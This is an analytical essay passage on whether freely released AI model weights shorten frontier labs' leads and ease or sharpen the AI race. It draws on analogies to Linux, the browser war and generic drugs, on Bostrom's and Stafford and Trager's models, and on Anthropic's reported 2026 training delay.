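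One objection to applying this evidence to AI is that drug companies get years of protection, while AI labs get months. Branstetter and colleagues cite a disputed estimate that a new drug costs almost $2.6 billion to develop. To recover that with only the guaranteed five years of protection, a company would have to make about $43 million a month from the drug, but with four months it would have to make $650 million a month. Few drugs could make that much, especially in their first months on sale, when doctors are still learning about them.

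AI companies can sell a new product much faster than drug companies can. Anthropic's revenue averaged more than $5 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026, though it had to pay for computing out of that. It also releases its next model within months, whereas a drug often takes more than ten years to develop. So a lead of only four months is less of a handicap than it looks, as long as customers quickly move to each new model.

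Generic drugs also affect the companies they compete with differently than free AI models do. A generic is medically equivalent to the original, so patients lose nothing by switching, while the best free AI model is usually somewhat behind the best paid one. But copying an old heart drug brings a company no closer to inventing the next one, whereas Moonshot, when it publishes a model, is also building the skills and reputation it needs to compete for the lead.

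### How well the comparisons fit frontier AI

| Feature | Linux | Browsers | Generic drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the next generation | Many small changes, which hundreds of employers pay for | More than $100 million a year at Microsoft | Perhaps billions for a new drug, far less for a copy | A large training run for each developer, including those that give models away |
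| How long a leader is protected | Several years, while Linux improved | Until a rival builds a better browser | At least five years for a new chemical drug, and often more than ten | About three or four months |
| Who funds the free or cheap version | Companies that sell chips, cloud services or support | Microsoft, to protect Windows, and later Google, to protect search | Generic makers, from their own sales | Companies with other businesses, and newer labs that want users |
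| Is there a strategic prize? | Very little | Control over which system other programs depend on | Very little | Faster research, influence over AI and military power |
| Can the product improve itself? | No | No | No | Partly, since models already write much of the code used to build their successors |

Generic drugs best support the view that free models calm the race, because new drug research has measurably fallen where copies are common. But a drug company can move from heart drugs to cancer drugs, while a lab uses one training run to build a model that does many kinds of work. If free models catch up across most of that work, the lab has fewer areas without free competitors to invest in, and investment could fall more than it did for drugs. On the other hand, a drug company gains little from a new heart drug apart from sales. If an AI lab's leaders also want influence or faster research,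 lower sales should change their plans less.

The browser war supports both replies to the calming argument. Microsoft invested more when a rival threatened it, and it wanted something other than browser sales. But it could fund that investment with revenue from Windows, and few of today's leading AI labs have another business that large.

Linux shows that a free product can ruin the companies that sell an expensive one while the industry around them keeps growing. It is less useful for predicting how fast frontier AI will advance, because the Unix companies had years to adjust as Linux improved, and none of them thought that the first to build a much better operating system would gain lasting power over the others.

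None of these products could help much to build its own successor. When Microsoft disbanded its browser team, it gave up some improvements to a product that earned nothing, and it could start again when Firefox appeared. If AI leads do compound, a lab that paused would fall further behind each month and might never catch up. It would therefore have a reason to keep going even if free models had removed all its profit, as long as someone would still pay for the chips.

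## Checking whether a shorter lead leaves room to slow down

A lab that stops to work on safety gives its rivals time to catch up, and how long it can stop without being overtaken depends on its lead. By shortening that lead, free models could make developers less careful even if they don't change what a lab gains by winning. They could also reduce both the lead and the gain from winning, which would give the leader less reason to hurry but also less time for safety work before rivals catch up.

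### Why Bostrom thought openness would tighten the race

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected openness to bring more developers close to the leader. He used "openness" to mean publishing code, algorithms and ideas as soon as practicable. He reasoned that if everyone has the same methods, developers will differ mainly in computing power and data, so they will be closer together at the end of the race.

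He worried most about safety work that nobody can do in advance. Suppose the system that keeps an AI under control takes six months to build and test, and engineers can't finish it until the AI is working. A developer that spends those six months may lose its lead to a close rival that is less careful. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one will skip the work, and the harder it is for them all to agree to do it.

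Suppose a lab needs three months for safety work. With a 12-month lead, it finishes nine months ahead. With a two-month lead, it finishes one month behind, so it has to leave the work incomplete to stay ahead. The race model by Armstrong and colleagues, including Bostrom, has a similar result: if the teams know each other's capabilities, halving the lead halves the leader's safety level unless enmity between them also falls.

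A safety measure can also use up a lead by making the AI less useful. Bostrom's example is an AI that runs a hundred times slower when it is safe. On Epoch AI's index, a four-month lead recently equaled about eight points. If a safeguard lowers a model's score by three points, a lab eight points ahead still leads by five, but a lab two points ahead falls one point behind.

Free models that shorten a lab's lead stop it from finishing its safety work only if the work would have fitted in the original lead but doesn't fit in the shorter one. If they cut the lead from 12 months to four, the lab can still finish work that takes three months, but not work that takes six. Work that takes five years wouldn't have fitted in either lead.

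Free models reduce a leading lab's room to slow down only if they come from its closest rival or help that rival. A lab that is three weeks ahead of another paid lab can't spend three months on safety and stay ahead, whether or not anyone publishes weights. But if the paid labs agree to slow down together, the developer of the best free model becomes their closest rival. Suppose three paid labs are within weeks of one another, the best free model is four months behind them, and every other developer is a year behind. The three could pause together for up to four months before the free model's developer caught up, compared with almost a year if that developer didn't exist.

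A developer can release a model's weights and keep its methods private, so publishing weights differs somewhat from what Bostrom meant by openness. Free weights can therefore bring many followers close to the frontier without making them equally able to pass the leader.

Bostrom also saw benefits in openness. He expected its short-term effects to be mostly good, because free software spreads useful techniques cheaply. In the long term, he thought openness would make a small group less likely to control advanced AI and keep the benefits. He favored openness about safety methods and developers' goals, and wanted outsiders to be able to help with safety work and supervise a project's plans. He was more skeptical that many AIs would keep one another in check, since AIs built from the same published code might share a flaw. He expected a little more openness to have only a modest effect on the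 speed of AI development, so his main objection was that openness would make the race closer.

### When a short lead makes pausing cheap

A short lead can also be a reason to pause. If a follower will catch up in two months whatever the leader does, the leader may lose only two months of extra income by pausing. The table shows how much two labs lose from a three-month pause under different kinds of prize.

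| Prize | Lab with a 12-month lead | Lab with a two-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion for whoever arrives first | Loses nothing | Loses all $100 billion |
| $1 billion for each month ahead | Loses $3 billion of $12 billion | Loses $2 billion, which is all of it |

Bostrom's argument holds only if the prize is like the one in the top row, which the winner keeps even after others reach the same capability. A military advantage that lets one country disarm its rivals would be such a prize, and so would a research lead that keeps growing. The argument that pausing is cheap holds only if a lab earns the prize month by month and can compete for it again with its next model. Customers must also be willing to come back, because if they leave for good when a rival takes the lead, the lab with the two-month lead loses much more than $2 billion.

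Even with a monthly prize, the lab with the shorter lead loses everything it was earning from being ahead. A rich company could accept that loss, but a lab with large computing bills might not survive it.

Even if the leader loses little by pausing, the pause may not achieve much. If the leader waits three months and a follower with a two-month lag skips the safety work, an unsafe AI still arrives after two months. The pause would then prevent only the leader's own mistakes. It would do more good if the leader published its safety methods and the follower used them.

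Followers that copy the leader may slow down when it does. In its July 2026 statement on open weights, Anthropic said distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of American ones, but not level with them. Suppose the leader is eight points ahead and a follower gains two points a month. If the leader pauses for three months and the follower does all its own research, the lead falls to two points. If half the follower's progress comes from copying new releases, and the leader releases nothing during the pause, the lead falls only to five points.

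### Trading technology for restraint

A leader could also try to persuade its closest rival to stop. *The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), studies a bargain in which the leader shares some technology and the laggard gives up the race in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons can get such help if they agree not to build any.

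Their model has two states, one ahead of the other. In each round:

1. Each state decides whether to pay for research. Research may produce a discovery, and it may cause an accident that harms both states.
2. If a discovery produces transformative AI, the race ends. The winner gains a lasting benefit and the loser bears a lasting cost. Nobody knows in advance which discovery it will be.
3. Otherwise, the leader can share some of what it knows.

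Ordinary discoveries are valuable too. Both states benefit from what they both know, and the leader alone benefits from the rest.

Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the bargain, both go back to racing. The laggard gets technology without paying for research, and the leader no longer has to worry that the laggard will overtake it. Both also suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader experiments.

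Whether the states accept the bargain depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one numerical example, they accept it only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one, the laggard would rather try to overtake. If it is three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its technology. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

It appears when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that a laggard keeps doing research even with almost no chance of winning. If they are worth less, a laggard that is far enough behind will accept a deal or drop out on its own. If they are worth too much compared with the expected harm from accidents, the states race however large or small the gap is. That is discouraging for AI in 2026, because ordinary discoveries already earn labs billions of dollars. But a larger final prize can make a deal easier,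 because a leader with more to lose will accept one at a wider gap.

Free models that narrow the gap could therefore calm the race or intensify it. They might bring a developer far behind close enough for the leader to take it seriously, or bring one already close so near that it would rather race.

Cash works less well than technology in this model. A laggard that receives one large payment can keep the money and continue racing. Regular payments fail because the laggard can foresee that the leader will stop paying once the laggard is too far behind to threaten it. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to race again if the leader breaks its promise.

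But the leader must also be able to stop sharing. Suppose its technology is worth $8 billion a year to the laggard, and the laggard's own frontier program is worth $5 billion a year after costs, counting its chance of winning. If the leader shares only while the laggard holds back, the laggard can't have both, so it holds back and takes the $8 billion. If the leader publishes everything unconditionally, the laggard gets the $8 billion either way and can add the value of its own program by racing. That program may be worth less than $5 billion once so much is free, but the laggard has no reason to stop as long as it is worth anything.

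OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed, so they can still trade access to them, but other developers' free models make that access less valuable. Suppose the US offers a third country six-month-old models in exchange for not starting a frontier program. If the country can download a Chinese model that is only four months behind, the offer is worth very little. Distillation weakens a bargain with China in the same way, since Chinese labs get some of the leader's technology without promising anything in return.

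The US could instead offer computing power, which doesn't come with free weights. If it rented out chips in data centers it controlled, it could cut off a country that broke its promise. Shipping chips abroad would give it less leverage, because the buyer could keep them and race anyway.

The nuclear precedent is encouraging but not conclusive. Stafford and Trager say about 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons, and only nine have done so. But many of the others have allies that promise to protect them, and critics say civilian nuclear assistance has spread knowledge useful for weapons. That problem could be worse for AI, because a model that helps with ordinary programming can also help a country build its next model.

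### What Anthropic's six-week delay cost

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Willison reports that they were worried about intense competitive pressure. They evidently didn't expect their employers to solve the problem alone.

In his September essay, Amodei argued that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a lead is most useful late in the race, as Bostrom assumed.

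Amodei proposed letting independent evaluators work inside each company, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to letting in the evaluators. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by that night, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly supported his call. They gave up little by supporting it, because a limit that binds every lab doesn't require any of them to fall behind the others.

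The delay Amodei announced in November is better evidence, because Anthropic acted alone. It postponed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would wait longer if necessary. The forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead and lost all six weeks, it gave up half its lead.

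Anthropic probably lost much less. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Three days is about 3% of a three-month lead. Anthropic postponed one training run but didn't stop its research, so its staff can keep improving their methods.

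Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence. Lifland reports the project's own estimates for two earlier milestones.

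| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

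The waits have more effect than the training delay because the forecasters assume labs repeat the waits with every new model. Even so, labs can continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these estimates come from one family of forecasting models, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

The training delay may have hurt Anthropic's sales more than its research. If the delay makes the next model six weeks late and rivals catch up on schedule, Anthropic has six fewer weeks to charge extra for that model. It would lose about $1.4 billion, at the $1 billion for each month ahead used in the table of prizes above. The delay suggests that Anthropic will risk some of the commercial prize for safety. It is much weaker evidence of whether the company would give up a lead in AI research.

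Parrack (2026) writes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release had delayed OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, by weeks to months. Anthropic may therefore have lost little or no ground to OpenAI. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural break between training runs. The announcement alone can't rule this out, though independent evaluators inside the company may be able to tell.

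Part of the delay could help Anthropic stay ahead, since one of the delay's main purposes was to protect the model's weights from theft. Suppose Anthropic has a three-month lead, theft would erase it, and better security would remove that risk. Counting only this benefit, a delay that shortens the lead by six weeks is worthwhile if the chance of theft is above 50%, while for a delay that shortens it by three days, a chance of about 3% is enough. A lab that cared only about winning might therefore have made the same choice.

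Another commenter guessed that Anthropic was less worried about Chinese rivals because American labs had made distillation harder. If so, the delay would fit Bostrom's argument well, because a safer lead would have given Anthropic more room for caution. Anthropic hasn't given this as a reason for the delay.

### Chinese rivals as a limit on restraint

In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. When discussing the delay, he wrote that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He presents Chinese developers as the limit on how much the US can slow down, whether or not they publish their weights.

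Releasing models for free could still help Chinese labs stay close by bringing them users and feedback and letting them build on one another's models. But the labs' statements provide little direct evidence that free models prevent them from slowing down.

Anthropic has described the size of its advantage differently at different times. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July the company asked for tighter export controls and said Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes Amodei's view by November, when he thought the US had a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Both claims can be true, especially if controls widen the gap. But the July warning supports export controls, which would also weaken Anthropic's competitors.

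Parrack makes the strongest case that the US has room to slow down. He argues that its main advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power, and that a few months' lead in research matters less. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. At that rate, if the American lab paused until the Chinese lab caught up, it would then gain 0.9 months of lead for every month of work, and could rebuild a four-month lead in about four and a half months.

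On this view, the US can regain a lost lead, and free weights do little to prevent that because they don't give China more chips. But the plan fails if something decisive happens while the two countries are level, if export controls stop working, or if China combines its chips in one project. The timing is a particular problem. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. If that is right, a lab that gave up its lead in early 2027 might not have four and a half months to rebuild it.

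The slowdowns these people think necessary are also longer than the lead. Amodei wants an extra year or two, but he says American labs are usually no more than a year ahead of Chinese models. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Removing free models would not give the US enough time for either, so a slowdown that long would need an agreement with China. Free models matter more for precautions that take weeks or a few months.

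Amodei and Lifland disagree about how to reach an agreement with China. Amodei would keep the export controls while seeking coordination. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious. If negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as the race allowed. In Stafford and Trager's model, either plan could fail. A long pause could bring China so close that it would rather overtake the US than make a deal, and strict controls could put the US so far ahead that it no longer wanted a deal.
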